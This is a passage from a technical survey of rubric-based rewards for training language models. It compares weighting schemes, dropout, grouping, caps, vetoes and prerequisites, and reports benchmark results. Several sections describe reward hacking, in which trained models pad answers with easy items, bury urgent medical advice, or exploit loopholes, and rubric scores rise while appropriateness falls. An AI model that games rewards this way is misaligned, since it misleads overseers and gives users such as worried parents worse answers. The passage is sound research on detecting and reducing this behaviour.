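where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones. Multiplying by $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ converts correlated scores into uncorrelated ones with equal variance, and the method counts each of those equally.

Suppose $k$ criteria have equal variance, every pair of them has correlation $r$, and none correlates with the rest of the rubric. After scaling the variances to one, each row of their part of the matrix adds up to $1+(k-1)r$. Each criterion therefore gets a weight of

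$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+(k-1)r}} .$$

Using the full inverse, $\Sigma^{-1}\mathbf{1}$, would remove the square root. The table gives the combined weight of three such criteria, with an unrelated criterion weighted 1.

| Correlation between the three criteria | Uniform weights | Whitened weights | Inverse-covariance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 | 3.00 | 2.12 | 1.50 |
| 0.8 | 3.00 | 1.86 | 1.15 |
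| Approaching 1 | 3.00 | 1.73 | 1.00 |

Whitening therefore discounts copies without bringing them down to the weight of one criterion. As the correlation approaches 1, $k$ copies still carry $\sqrt{k}$ times the weight of one, so stating a requirement four times doubles its weight. Only the inverse-covariance weights bring the total back to one. (With exact copies, the matrix has no inverse, so these figures are limits.)

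The error bound behind the method would favour the full inverse if every criterion were equally good at identifying the better answer. Shen, Qiu and colleagues have no labelled pairs from which to learn how good each criterion is, so they assume that each whitened score is equally likely to carry useful information. Copies of a criterion break this assumption, because whitening divides one requirement's information among them.

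Weighting by the full inverse covariance can give a general criterion a negative weight when the rubric also lists special cases of it. Suppose a general criterion has a correlation of 0.6 with each of two special cases, which are uncorrelated with each other. The inverse-covariance weights are 1.43 for each special case and −0.71 for the general criterion, so an answer would lose points for meeting that criterion. Whitening gives much more sensible weights of 1.00 for each special case and 0.36 for the general criterion.

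In the fever rubric, answer B includes five extras that A leaves out, such as common causes and hospital tests. The extras don't repeat one another, but long answers probably tend to include them all. If each pair of extras had a correlation of 0.8 and no other criteria were correlated, whitening would cut their combined weight from 5 to 2.44, and B would still win by 5.44 points to 5. Inverse-covariance weights would cut the extras' combined weight to 1.19, and A would win by 5 to 4.19. Correlation-based weights can therefore reduce the tilt toward listable content even when nothing is counted twice. By the same arithmetic, they would also reduce the weight of five essential warnings that tend to appear together in careful answers.

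The theory does not always justify that discount. In the error bound, $\Sigma$ describes the criteria's errors, the part of their verdicts that the true preference does not explain. The weights instead use the covariance of the scores, which also rises when two criteria both track quality. In the careful-and-careless case, the errors are independent, but whitening the scores would still lower each criterion's weight to 0.78.

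### How much whitening helps

Shen, Qiu and colleagues compared three ways of weighting the same kind of decomposed rubric. The table shows how often the judge chose the better answer.

| Weights | JudgeBench, GPT-4o | PPE, GPT-4o | JudgeBench, Llama 3.1-405B | PPE, Llama 3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 70.0% | 71.2% | 61.1% | 68.2% |
| Assigned by a language model | 72.4% | 72.6% | 63.5% | 69.7% |
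| Whitened | 73.3% | 73.7% | 64.8% | 70.9% |

Whitening came first in all four comparisons. With GPT-4o on JudgeBench, it beat uniform weights by 3.3 percentage points, or about 12 of the 350 pairs. But it beat a language model's ordinary importance weights by only about three pairs, so most of the gain over uniform weights did not require measuring correlations. The 1.1-point advantage on PPE is more convincing because it represents more than 100 pairs.

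Stronger evidence comes from running the decomposition longer, which adds more correlated criteria. On JudgeBench, this cut accuracy by 3.7 points with uniform weights but only from 73.3% to 73.1% with whitened weights, as one would expect if correlated criteria were causing the loss. In training, whitening also raised scores on a general benchmark, from 81.3 to 82.8 for Qwen3-4B and from 68.6 to 71.1 for Llama 3.1-8B.

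### Weighting by variation and non-redundancy

Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MatrixReward*, recalculate the weights for each group of answers during training. The model writes eight answers to a prompt, and a judge compares every pair under each criterion. Each answer's share of wins, with ties counting as half, goes into a table with a row for each answer and a column for each criterion. The researchers rescale each column to run from 0 to 1 and weight criterion $k$ in proportion to

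$$d_k=\sigma_k\sum_{\ell\neq k}(1-\rho_{k\ell}),$$

where $\sigma_k$ is the column's standard deviation and $\rho_{k\ell}$ is its correlation with column $\ell$. A criterion gets more weight if it separates the eight answers well, and less if its column resembles the others.

Suppose a rubric has five criteria, two of them identical and the rest uncorrelated, all with the same standard deviation. The sum is 3 for each copy and 4 for each of the other three criteria, so the two copies together get 6/18, or 33%, of the total weight. They would get 40% under equal weights and 25% if they were merged into one criterion, so this formula also corrects only part of the repetition.

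The method then mixes these weights with the importance points assigned when the rubric was written. If all the points are equal, the final weights come entirely from the comparisons. In the published example, about a poem, the points are unequal and the comparisons supply only 0.16 of the mix. Each criterion's final weight is within about 0.01 of its original share.

In its last step, MatrixReward scores each answer by its distance from the best and worst results observed under every criterion, instead of adding up the weighted columns. With this kind of distance, two identical columns count about 1.41 times as much as one, not twice as much. Together with the lower weights, this would leave the two copies in the five-criterion example with only slightly more influence than one ordinary criterion.

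Shen, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with several versions of the method, and averaged its scores on four benchmarks of writing and general assistance.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full method | 63.02 |
| Original importance points only | 60.24 |
| Variation, ignoring correlations | 61.46 |
| Weights from the main patterns that criteria share | 62.16 |
| Full weights, but added up instead of using distances | 59.83 |
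| Distance with a full correction for correlation | 61.05 |

Discounting redundancy may explain part of the 1.56-point gap between the full method and the version that ignores correlations, although the two also measure variation differently. But the version based on shared patterns scored only 0.86 points below the full method, even though it tends to do almost the opposite, giving more weight to criteria that vary with the others. The full correction for correlation also did worse than the ordinary distance, perhaps because it removed differences in quality that several criteria had correctly detected.

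The experiment's rubrics have little redundancy to remove, because each has only three to five criteria and the model that writes them is instructed to avoid duplicates. The same judge, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, graded answers in training and on the benchmarks, so some of the gains may reflect what that judge tends to score highly.

### Dropping related criteria together

*Rubric Dropout* keeps the rubric and its points unchanged but ignores a random subset of the criteria at each training step. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable, and testing always uses the full rubric. This is meant to stop a model from relying on a trick that satisfies one criterion every time, such as opening every answer with a summary.

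Restatements weaken this protection. If the program drops each criterion independently with probability $f$, it removes all $r$ copies of a requirement with probability only $f^r$. At a rate of 50%, a requirement stated three times disappears one time in eight, and otherwise at least one copy still rewards the behaviour. Block dropout drops or keeps all the copies together, so at the same rate the requirement disappears half the time.

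The researchers group criteria by the meaning of their text, without using the verdicts. They convert each criterion into a list of numbers representing its meaning and link pairs with a similarity of at least 0.62. Linked criteria form a block, unless there are so many that they probably share a topic rather than a single requirement.

They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes on medical and science rubrics from RubricHub, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, then graded the models on other rubric benchmarks. The table shows the average scores it gave the models late in training, and how much using blocks at the 50% rate changed those scores.

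| Subject and model size | No dropout | 30% dropped | 50% dropped | Change from blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine, 8B | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 | +0.8 |
| Medicine, 4B | 23.2 | 23.9 | 26.2 | +2.8 |
| Medicine, 1.7B | 16.3 | 18.0 | 16.3 | +1.9 |
| Science, 8B | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 | +1.5 |
| Science, 4B | 41.6 | 47.0 | 43.7 | +1.8 |
| Science, 1.7B | 34.4 | 36.8 | 37.8 | +2.2 |

Dropping criteria mainly slowed the decline that came with long training. Peak scores were similar with and without dropout. The 8B medical model trained without dropout peaked at 31.2, above the late-training average for either dropout rate, so stopping training at the peak might have worked as well. However, a developer would need the expensive stronger judge to find that peak.

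Scores were higher with blocks in all six comparisons, but nearly every result comes from a single run. The researchers trained only the 4B medical model twice with each method. The +2.8 in the table compares the later runs, which scored 25.9 with blocks and 23.1 without. In the earlier runs, the model scored lower with blocks, 25.1 against 26.2. The two runs without blocks differ by 3.1 points, more than any gain in the table. Six improvements out of six are still encouraging, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

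Neither version corrects repeated credit. *Rubric Dropout* shows that random dropping shrinks every criterion's average contribution by the same factor, before the training program standardises the scores, so a requirement stated three times still has three times the weight on average. Dropping criteria in blocks makes the reward for that requirement vary more, which may discourage tricks, but a developer who wants the requirement to count once still has to merge the copies or reduce their points.

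### Estimating correlations from eight answers

Each prompt has its own rubric, so a developer must estimate the correlations between its criteria from answers to that prompt, often only eight of them. Recursive Rubric Decomposition typically ends with about 20 criteria. A covariance matrix estimated from eight answers alone has no inverse square root, because eight answers can't vary in 20 independent directions. Shen, Qiu and colleagues prove that their weights are stable when the estimate is close enough to the true matrix, but eight answers can't meet that condition for 20 criteria. A developer would need more answers or some way of stabilising the estimate.

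Chance agreement is also common in small samples. The decomposition favours criteria that no more than two of the eight sample answers meet. If 20 unrelated criteria were each met by exactly two answers at random, any given pair of criteria would have a 1 in 28 chance of being met by the same two. There are 190 pairs, so about seven would look like perfect copies. MatrixReward is less prone to this because it has far fewer criteria and compares answers in more detail, but its correlations are also based on eight answers.

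### Correlations that change as the model learns

Two criteria that are unrelated at the start of training can come to be satisfied together by the end. For example, a model that learns one template can meet both "uses clear headings" and "presents the steps in order" every time. *Rubric Dropout* describes this kind of change in the science model trained without dropout, whose answers late in training consisted largely of repeated headers and placeholder lists. Weights that a developer calculated before training would not reflect this change.

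MatrixReward updates its weights with every group of answers, so a criterion can lose weight because the model has almost learned it. Suppose the number of answers in a group of eight that recommend urgent care rises from four to seven. Ignoring correlations between criteria, MatrixReward would cut that criterion's weight to about two thirds of what it was, while whitening would raise it to about one and a half times what it was. Neither adjustment depends on how dangerous the omission is, though the importance points in MatrixReward's mix can offset part of the cut.

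*Rubric Dropout* also tested POW3R, a method that gives more weight to criteria on which the current answers disagree. It scored 27.0 on the medical comparison, below the 28.2 for training without adjustment. The researchers suggest that the extra weight went to the criteria the model was learning to exploit. Their version left out POW3R's smoothing over time, so this isn't a full test of the method.

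Blocks based on text avoid this instability because a rubric's wording doesn't change during training, but they can still be wrong from the start. In the nursemaid's elbow rubric, the two criteria about the peak age ended up in different blocks, so the statement can still earn credit under one after the program drops the other. One of them shares its block with criteria about the wider age range, which is a different fact.

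### A requirement stated twice on purpose

A rubric writer may repeat a requirement to emphasise it. Fu and colleagues keep paraphrases partly because a requirement that several roles produce independently is probably important, and merging the paraphrases would weaken that emphasis. They also worry that a model deciding which criteria to merge would introduce its own biases. Their rubrics identified the better answer on 74.8% of JudgeBench with GPT-OSS-120B, compared with 67.8% for rubrics written in a single role from sample answers. But this compares several roles with one, so it doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the paraphrases.

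The agreement is also weaker evidence than it seems, because one model plays all five roles. The model may repeat a requirement because it matters, or because it is the most obvious one to write down. Facts and topics are easier to think of than good emphasis, so counting repetitions as votes could add to the tilt toward listable content.

Merging duplicate criteria can preserve deliberate emphasis. If the fever rubric lists urgent care twice, at one point each, the writer can replace the pair with one criterion worth two points and leave its effective weight unchanged. Keeping only one point would halve that weight. The points should be added only if the repetition was deliberate, and since neither the wording nor the verdicts show whether it was, a person has to decide how much urgent care should count.

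## Trading a missed judgement for many easy points

A rubric with no repeated criteria still allows compensation, which means making up for a failed criterion, even the most important one, by meeting easier ones. In the fever example, answer B buries the urgent advice but makes up the points by covering extras such as common causes and hospital tests.

Every weighted sum allows compensation. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that training on a sum also makes the easiest criteria the rational target. Let $p_i$ be the probability that a model's answer meets criterion $i$. If all points are positive, the expected score is

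$$\frac{\sum_i w_i p_i}{\sum_i w_i},$$

so raising $p_i$ by one percentage point earns the same amount for any two criteria with equal points, however much harder one is to meet. Suppose a model mentions feeds in 10% of its answers to the fever question and puts urgent care first in 50%. Ending every answer with a line about feeds would add 0.09 to its expected score. Learning to recognise an emergency and lead with it might raise the other figure from 50% to 60%, which would add 0.01. The argument concerns what the score rewards and doesn't prove that training will find the easy route, so the researchers tested both.

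### Editing answers before any training

The researchers took an untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases, edited them in several ways and measured how the reward changed. They scored each edited answer with the usual sum, and again with the same criteria sorted into groups that earn credit only if the answer meets every criterion in them. The table gives the changes on a scale of 0 to 100.

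| Edit to the answer | Summed criteria | Same criteria in groups |
|---|---|---|
| Name a specific item without analysing it | +7.3 | −0.3 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 |
| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 |
| Reword without changing the meaning | +1.1 | +1.1 |

If the two effects add, an answer that dropped its key advice and named one more item would gain about six points under the sum. The needless test and the missing advice made almost no difference to the reward, since changes of about a point are no larger than the effect of rewording.

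Grouping criteria removed the points gained by naming an item but didn't increase the points lost by deleting the key advice, likely because the untrained model's answers already failed most groups and had few points left to lose. Grouping therefore weakens the incentive to add easy material much more than it strengthens the incentive to keep the main point.

### Higher scores and worse medical answers

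In the medical experiment described earlier, training on summed criteria raised Qwen3-4B's rubric score on HealthBench from 26.6 to 32.1 but cut its appropriateness score, which is based on physician criteria kept out of training, from 54.1 to 26.0. The larger Qwen3-8B's appropriateness score fell from 62.5 to 29.5. When the researchers repeated the 4B runs and tested the model every 50 steps, most of the fall in appropriateness came within the first 50 of 300 steps.

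One test prompt resembles the made-up fever example. The user writes only "My baby has a fever", and two physician criteria apply. One requires a referral that conveys enough urgency without alarming the parent and isn't so wordy or indirect that it distracts them from seeking care. The other requires the answer to ask for the information needed to tell whether this is an emergency, or to give advice for the likely possibilities. The trained model's 10,890-character answer failed both criteria.

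The average answer grew from about 3,000 characters to 11,700. If the judge had simply preferred long text, appropriateness scores should have risen, but they fell. The size of the fall depends on the judge. It was 28.1 points with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which produced the figures above, 19.3 with GPT-5.6-luna, and only 8.2 with a model from the same family as the training judge. No clinicians graded these answers. In a separate check, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians almost as well as physicians agreed with one another overall (0.62 against 0.65), but the gap was wider on criteria about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57).

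### Changing one part of the reward at a time

The researchers then changed the reward in different ways and retrained the 4B model. Each result below is an average over three seeds.

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Rubric score | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 characters |
| Summed criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Summed, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
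| Summed, with new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
| Same criteria in groups that must fully hold | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Whole list scored at once | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric, the researchers' method | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Cutting the answers by 42% recovered only about one point of appropriateness. A length limit forces the model to leave things out, but keeping the easy items still earns more reward. This is stronger evidence than adjusting a finished score for length, because the model trained under the limit.

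The new weights tripled the points for criteria tagged as critical, gave no points for duplicates and formatting criteria, and turned rewards for needless tests into small penalties. If all criteria had started with equal points, the critical ones would have gone from 13.5% of the points to about 38%. Appropriateness still didn't recover. However, a content criterion gives the same credit wherever the advice appears, so tripling its points doesn't discourage burying the advice. The experiment casts doubt on giving important content more points, but it didn't test giving emphasis and relevance a larger share of the score.

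Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, and giving the whole list a single rating recovered 10.7. In ProRubric, a language model sorts each prompt's criteria into two to five groups, such as recognising an emergency or explaining the tests to expect, and also rewrites each group as a short description. Each description ends with a failure clause, which names something that makes the answer fail the whole group. Each group is worth the combined points of its original criteria.

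In one published example, a patient has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original 32 criteria total 233 points. ProRubric turns them into four groups: emergency recognition (59 points), possible causes (118), expected tests (36) and clear communication (20). Possible causes still account for half the score because the groups keep the weight from the original list. An answer fails the emergency group if it omits either urgent evaluation or advice not to eat or drink. An answer that clearly sends the patient to hospital could therefore get no points for doing so.

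After training with ProRubric, the model still scores 17.3 points lower on appropriateness than the untrained model. The researchers attribute the remaining gap to the final score, which still adds up the groups of criteria, so a high score in one group can offset a low score in another. The trained model's answers are also more than three times as long as the untrained model's. Its answer to "My baby has a fever" meets both physician criteria and is about half as long as the one from summed training, but it still runs to 5,277 characters.

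Training can also include a penalty for drifting away from the untrained model. With a strong penalty, summed training kept appropriateness at 49.3 but raised the rubric score only to 28.4, so the model kept its judgment mainly by learning little. ProRubric with a weaker penalty gave an appropriateness score of 48.0 and a rubric score of 30.5, which may be a better compromise than either extreme.

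The other comparison trained the model to imitate the high-scoring answers that RubricHub supplies, without reinforcement learning. Appropriateness rose to 66.3, far above ProRubric, with about the same HealthBench score. The answers came from a stronger model, which probably explains much of the gain. They had also been selected by summed rubric score, so using a sum to choose the best of a few good answers doesn't do the damage that prolonged training against it does. Imitation lowered some scores elsewhere, including a 12-point drop for the 8B model on a difficult science test.

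### Medicine, science, dialogue and writing

To compare subjects, the researchers scored answers to 200 prompts per subject on four general criteria: whether the answer deals with the main request first, suits the person's circumstances, includes only helpful material, and separates supported claims from uncertain ones. The next table shows how training changed this score and what reward two edits to untrained answers would have earned under summed criteria.

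| Subject | Change after summed training | Change after ProRubric | Reward for naming an item | Reward for adding unrequested material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Medicine rubrics give the most reward for naming an item, and quality fell most in medicine. Science criteria often require a derivation, such as working out a threshold energy, and 195 of 300 attempts to name an item left the science reward unchanged. Science quality still fell, which the researchers attribute to the reward for adding real material. But writing rubrics reward added material more than science rubrics do, and writing quality rose. The researchers leave this unresolved, but suggest that writing models may work new material into the text instead of appending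 it. When they tested placement directly, it made little difference to the reward.

In the science result, the model still answered the question but surrounded the answer with extras, so it didn't really trade away the main judgment. On the prompts used for blind comparisons, the share of answers that dealt with the main request first rose by one point, while the share that included only helpful material fell by about 35 points. Users also sometimes want broad answers. On a test of literature questions that rewards exhaustive coverage, summed training scored 62.9 and ProRubric 61.1.

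Unless much of the unrequested material happened to meet existing criteria, a lenient judge also contributed to its large rewards. The researchers describe it as correct and relevant material that no criterion asked for, so a perfectly accurate judge should have given it few points, if any.

### Missing criteria or summation

Mahmoud and colleagues attribute this kind of reversal to failures the rubric leaves out. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), a benchmark for attacking machine-written rubrics, also cites their work as evidence of limits in rubric design. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* instead attributes the reversal to summing the criteria, because combining the same criteria differently changes the result.

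Word-for-word grouping is the cleanest evidence for that position. Its worst seed (31.9) beat the best seed from summed training (28.4). Grouping adds no requirement, so both rewards are missing the same criteria, and missing criteria can't explain the difference. But grouping also reduces the reward gained from the judge's mistakes, because wrongly crediting one criterion adds no points if another in its group fails. Some of the gain could come from that, since every version used the same training judge.

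The effects of the other two changes are harder to isolate. A judge who rates the whole list can mark down a buried referral even if no criterion mentions it, so the rating may add standards that the list lacks. ProRubric's failure clauses are new requirements by design, and removing them led to a 2.3-point drop. In science, changing only the aggregation recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for ProRubric, so the rewriting seems to matter more there.

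The earlier experiment, which added one criterion about answering the question and staying in scope, tests the rival explanation. Combining that criterion with the changes in aggregation gives the following appropriateness scores.

| How the criteria combine | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Summed | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| Whole list scored at once | 36.7 | 44.1 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

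The added criterion helped under every method, and every other method beat the sum with or without it. Of the 28.1 lost points, the whole-list rating alone recovered 10.7, the added criterion alone recovered 8.2, and the two together recovered 18.1, leaving 10 unrecovered. The separate gains nearly add up to the combined gain, so the two changes seem to address largely different parts of the problem.

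The two explanations also overlap in principle. Suppose the fever rubric had an eleventh criterion that deducted points for burying the urgent advice. A one-point deduction would leave B ahead by 7 points to 5. A ten-point deduction would take B to −2, and no amount of extra content could make up for it. Adding a missing criterion with a large enough penalty can therefore prevent compensation even when points are simply added up, so the argument is partly about which part of the rubric to fix.

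### Limits on compensation in the fever example

Developers can limit how much easy points make up for a missed judgement by capping the credit for one kind of content, by requiring an answer to meet several criteria together, or by setting the score to zero when an answer fails an essential criterion. Each rule below uses the same ten verdicts.

| Scoring rule | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
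| Add up all ten criteria | 5/10 | 8/10 |
| Count at most four content points | 5/6 | 4/6 |
| Put all content in one all-or-nothing group | 2/10 | 8/10 |
| Group the criteria by stage of care | 4/10 | 0/10 |
| Score zero unless the three essential facts appear | 5/10 | 8/10 |
| Score zero unless urgent care comes first | 5/10 | 0/10 |

A does worse if all the content criteria form a single group, because A omits the extras and so loses credit even for the urgent advice. Grouping by stage of care puts the three content criteria that A meets in one group with "puts urgent care first", and all the other criteria in a second group. A meets every criterion in the first group and earns its four points. B fails the first group because of the order of its advice, and the second because of its length.

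Requiring the essential facts doesn't help A either, because B contains all of them. The zero-score rule reverses the result only when it applies to a quality criterion. Even with a joint requirement, then, the rubric's writer still has to decide which judgments matter, and a rubric made up almost entirely of content criteria has few quality criteria to require.

### Caps and who sets them

Research on factual accuracy offers an older example of a cap. Long answers about a person or topic have no complete list of facts to include, so Wei and colleagues proposed a measure called F1@K in 2024. As *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sets it out, an answer with $S$ supported and $N$ unsupported facts has

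$$\text{precision}=\frac{S}{S+N},\qquad \text{recall@}K=\min\!\left(\frac{S}{K},1\right).$$

F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two, an average that stays low if either is low. Suppose $K$ is 20. An answer with 20 supported facts and no errors scores 1. Another 20 supported facts would not raise the score, and if four errors came with them, it would fall to 0.95.

The choice of $K$ can reverse this preference. With $K$ at 100, the shorter answer scores 0.33 and the longer one 0.56. *FactAlign* (2024) uses 100 and tells models to give as many details as possible, while *HalluLens* (2025) describes the original measure as basing recall on the lengths people prefer. *Precise Information Control in Long-Form Text Generation* (2025) can set $K$ to the number of claims supplied, because its task is to include those claims. No such number is available for an answer to a worried parent. In the fever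 example, A wins with a cap of four, the two answers tie at five, and B wins again at six, so whoever sets the cap is deciding how much the parent should have to read.

A cap on the number of facts also doesn't account for which facts an answer includes. A short answer that listed warning signs, causes, feeding advice and hospital tests, but never told the parent to seek care, would earn four content points and the brevity point, tying with A at 5/6.

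Saturation is a softer version, where each addition raises the score less than the one before. The reward in *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) includes the logarithm of one plus the number of supported facts, so the hundredth fact adds about a tenth as much to that term as the tenth. The reward also has separate terms for precision and for whether the answer beats a reference answer. A relevance check like the latter needs substantial weight in the reward. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined FactGRPO, another reward based on supported and total claims, and found that it rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims because its relevance term contributed so little.

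In *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (2025), Huang, Zhuang and colleagues use saturation to limit the reward for excelling on one dimension. They also use vetoes and other alternatives to a plain sum of scores. Their trained model gained an average of 5.2 points across seven mostly open-ended benchmarks but lost 1.9 points on IFEval, which tests instruction following. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) found a similar pattern in a later independent test of the model. Both papers compare the trained model with the original, so their results don't show what saturation contributed.

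Some caps have the opposite purpose. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, use a judge's confidence in each verdict as a score, so the criteria it judges most confidently can outweigh the rest. To prevent this, they limit how far any one criterion can separate two answers. But they define the better answer as the one that meets more criteria, so their method, if it worked as intended, would rank B first on the fever question.

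### Vetoes

Gunjal and colleagues tell rubric writers that omitting an essential item "invalidates the response", but their weighted sum doesn't enforce this, because one important criterion and one optional one are together worth as much as an essential one.

A veto would set the reward to zero when an answer misses an essential judgement, so easy points couldn't make up for it. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), an answer about an image gets no reward if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. Additional criteria affect the score only if the answer passes that check. *V-Rubrics* (2026), also about images, removes the credit from positive criteria if the judge confirms a pitfall.

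Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, add vetoes during training, as they discover how the model is exploiting the rubric. At each step, a judge compares the model's highest-scoring answer with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. If the model appears to have exploited a loophole, the judge rewrites the criterion or adds a constraint. In one case, a user wanted a script for a sports broadcast and the rubric required only "a script", so the model wrote a computer program. The new constraint specified a broadcast script. If $r$ is the ordinary score and $s_j$ is 1 when the answer respects constraint $j$ and 0 otherwise, the reward is

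$$r\prod_j s_j .$$

One violation makes the product zero. Li, Song and colleagues tested whether this veto mattered by also training a version that averaged the constraints in with the other criteria. The table shows results for Qwen2.5-7B on three benchmarks of general assistance and instruction following. These results leave out CARE's second component, which sharpens criteria when it finds no loophole.

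| Training method | Arena-Hard | InfoBench | FollowBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric | 2.0 | 81.2 | 2.65 |
| New constraints, averaged in | 3.4 | 80.8 | 2.80 |
| New constraints with a veto | 5.3 | 82.9 | 2.91 |
| Same, but without reference answers | 4.4 | 77.4 | 2.57 |

Li, Song and colleagues blame reward hacking on flawed or missing criteria, but their results also support the case against adding up criterion scores. On all three benchmarks, the new constraints helped more as vetoes than as ordinary criteria.

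The last row shows the danger of a mistaken veto, which takes away a good answer's entire score, rather than the few points it would lose to an ordinary criterion that is wrong. When the judge had no reference answer, human reviewers agreed with only 67.1% of its decisions about loopholes, compared with 99.1% when it had one. Training then did worse than with the fixed rubric on two of the three benchmarks.

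Vetoes may also have less to correct than the medical results suggest. *FACES* (2026), a study of emotional-support conversations, defined a critical failure as an answer in the bottom quarter for either strategy or outcome. Only 2.4% of the answers that a weighted sum ranked in its top quarter were critical failures, and rules that make a low score harder to offset ranked none there. But training compares answers to the same prompt, and the weighted sum ranked a critical failure first for 14.9% of prompts. A gated rule reduced this only to 11.1%, since one answer has to rank first even when all the answers to a prompt are poor.

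### Prerequisites between criteria

A veto cancels the whole score, but sometimes one failure should affect only the criteria that depend on it. Credit for using evidence well makes little sense if the evidence is false. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method called GEAR, in which a language model marks which criteria in a rubric depend on others before training begins. If an answer fails a prerequisite, each dependent criterion keeps a fraction $\lambda$ of its credit: 0.6 for a weak dependency, 0.2 for a strong one and zero if the criterion doesn't apply.

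The method uses the judge's estimated probabilities instead of firm verdicts. If $p_i$ is the probability that the answer meets criterion $i$, its adjusted value is

$$\hat q_i=p_i\prod_{j}\bigl(\hat q_j+(1-\hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\bigr),$$

where $j$ runs over the prerequisites of $i$. Suppose that describing hospital tests strongly depends on telling the parent to seek care. An answer that certainly omits the advice keeps 20% of the credit for the tests. If the judge thinks there is an even chance that the advice is present, the answer keeps 60%.

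Lv, Chen and colleagues trained two small models with the same rubrics and judges, changing only how they combined the criteria. The scores below are averages over medical, writing and legal benchmarks.

| Combination rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| No credit without the prerequisite | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR, with partial credit | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The strict rule did worse than the sum, probably because one mistaken verdict can cancel the credit for several correct ones. The links themselves also mattered. On the medical benchmark, the real links scored 62.9, compared with 56.7 for the plain sum and 55.8 for randomly rearranged links.

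Lv, Chen and colleagues also tested the effect of rewording alone by writing each prerequisite into the dependent criterion's text and going back to a plain sum. The average for the two models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR. Rewording alone produced more than half of the gain, so here too the criteria and the way they combine both contributed.

The benchmarks score answers by rubric, so they may not reveal a decline in judgment like the one on the physician criteria. In a blind comparison of 250 pairs, people preferred GEAR's answer in 72.9% of non-tied cases, but they were judging how well answers fitted the rubric. GEAR also wouldn't change the result of the fever example, because B tells the parent to seek care and so satisfies the prerequisite and keeps its credit for every extra. Lv, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't supply a criterion the rubric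 omits.

### What strict groups do to learning

Strict groups remove many of the score differences that group-relative training learns from. Suppose an answer has a 70% chance of meeting each criterion, independently of the others. With four criteria in a group, an answer completes the group 24% of the time, and there is an 11% chance that all eight sampled answers fail. With eight criteria, those figures are 6% and 62%. When all eight answers fail, the group offers nothing to learn from, even if some came much closer than others.

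*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* tested an extreme case by merging each medical rubric into a single dimension with one verdict. For about two thirds of the prompts, all eight answers earned the same reward. Appropriateness was 36.9, about the same as with several groups, but the rubric score fell from 35.0 to 33.5.

Strict groups also delay the reward for learning the most important thing. Improving on one criterion raises the average score in proportion to the chance that the answer meets all the others in its group. If a group has four criteria and the model meets each of the other three half the time, mastering the fourth earns it only an eighth of the group's points on average. For example, a model that learned to put urgent care first would get no points for it whenever its answer failed to define a fever.

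The results barely changed when the researchers gave each ProRubric group one of four levels of credit instead of pass or fail, with appropriateness at 36.3 and the rubric score at 35.1. They therefore don't claim that requiring every criterion to hold is the better rule. At least in medicine, most of the benefit seems to come from judging related criteria together, which a developer can do while still giving partial credit.

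## Giving each quality a fixed share of the score

Caps and vetoes limit what easy points can buy, but a dimension's effective weight still grows with the number of its criteria. A developer can break that link by scoring each quality dimension separately and then combining the dimension scores at fixed shares. With equal shares,

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{D}\sum_{d=1}^{D} S_d ,$$

where $S_d$ is the fraction of a dimension's points that the answer earns and $D$ is the number of dimensions in the rubric. The weighted sum uses the effective weights in place of $1/D$.

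In the fever example, content and quality would each control half the score, so answer A would win by 0.69 to 0.50, as it did when each quality criterion was worth four points. Adding content criteria that only B meets could no longer reverse this result. With eighty content criteria, of which A still met three, A would win by 0.52 to 0.50. But the extra criteria would still dilute the other content criteria, and the three essentials would then make up less than 4% of the content score.

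A quality can get a share only if the rubric has at least one criterion for it. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a collection of 10,000 prompts about images, with 84,403 criteria in six categories. Style and presentation account for 2.8% of the criteria and, because these carry few points, about 1.9% of the points. With equal shares, style would get 17% of the points in a rubric that covers all six categories. But the collection has only about 2,400 style criteria, so at least three quarters of the rubrics have none and would still give style no weight.

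### A rising total and falling conciseness

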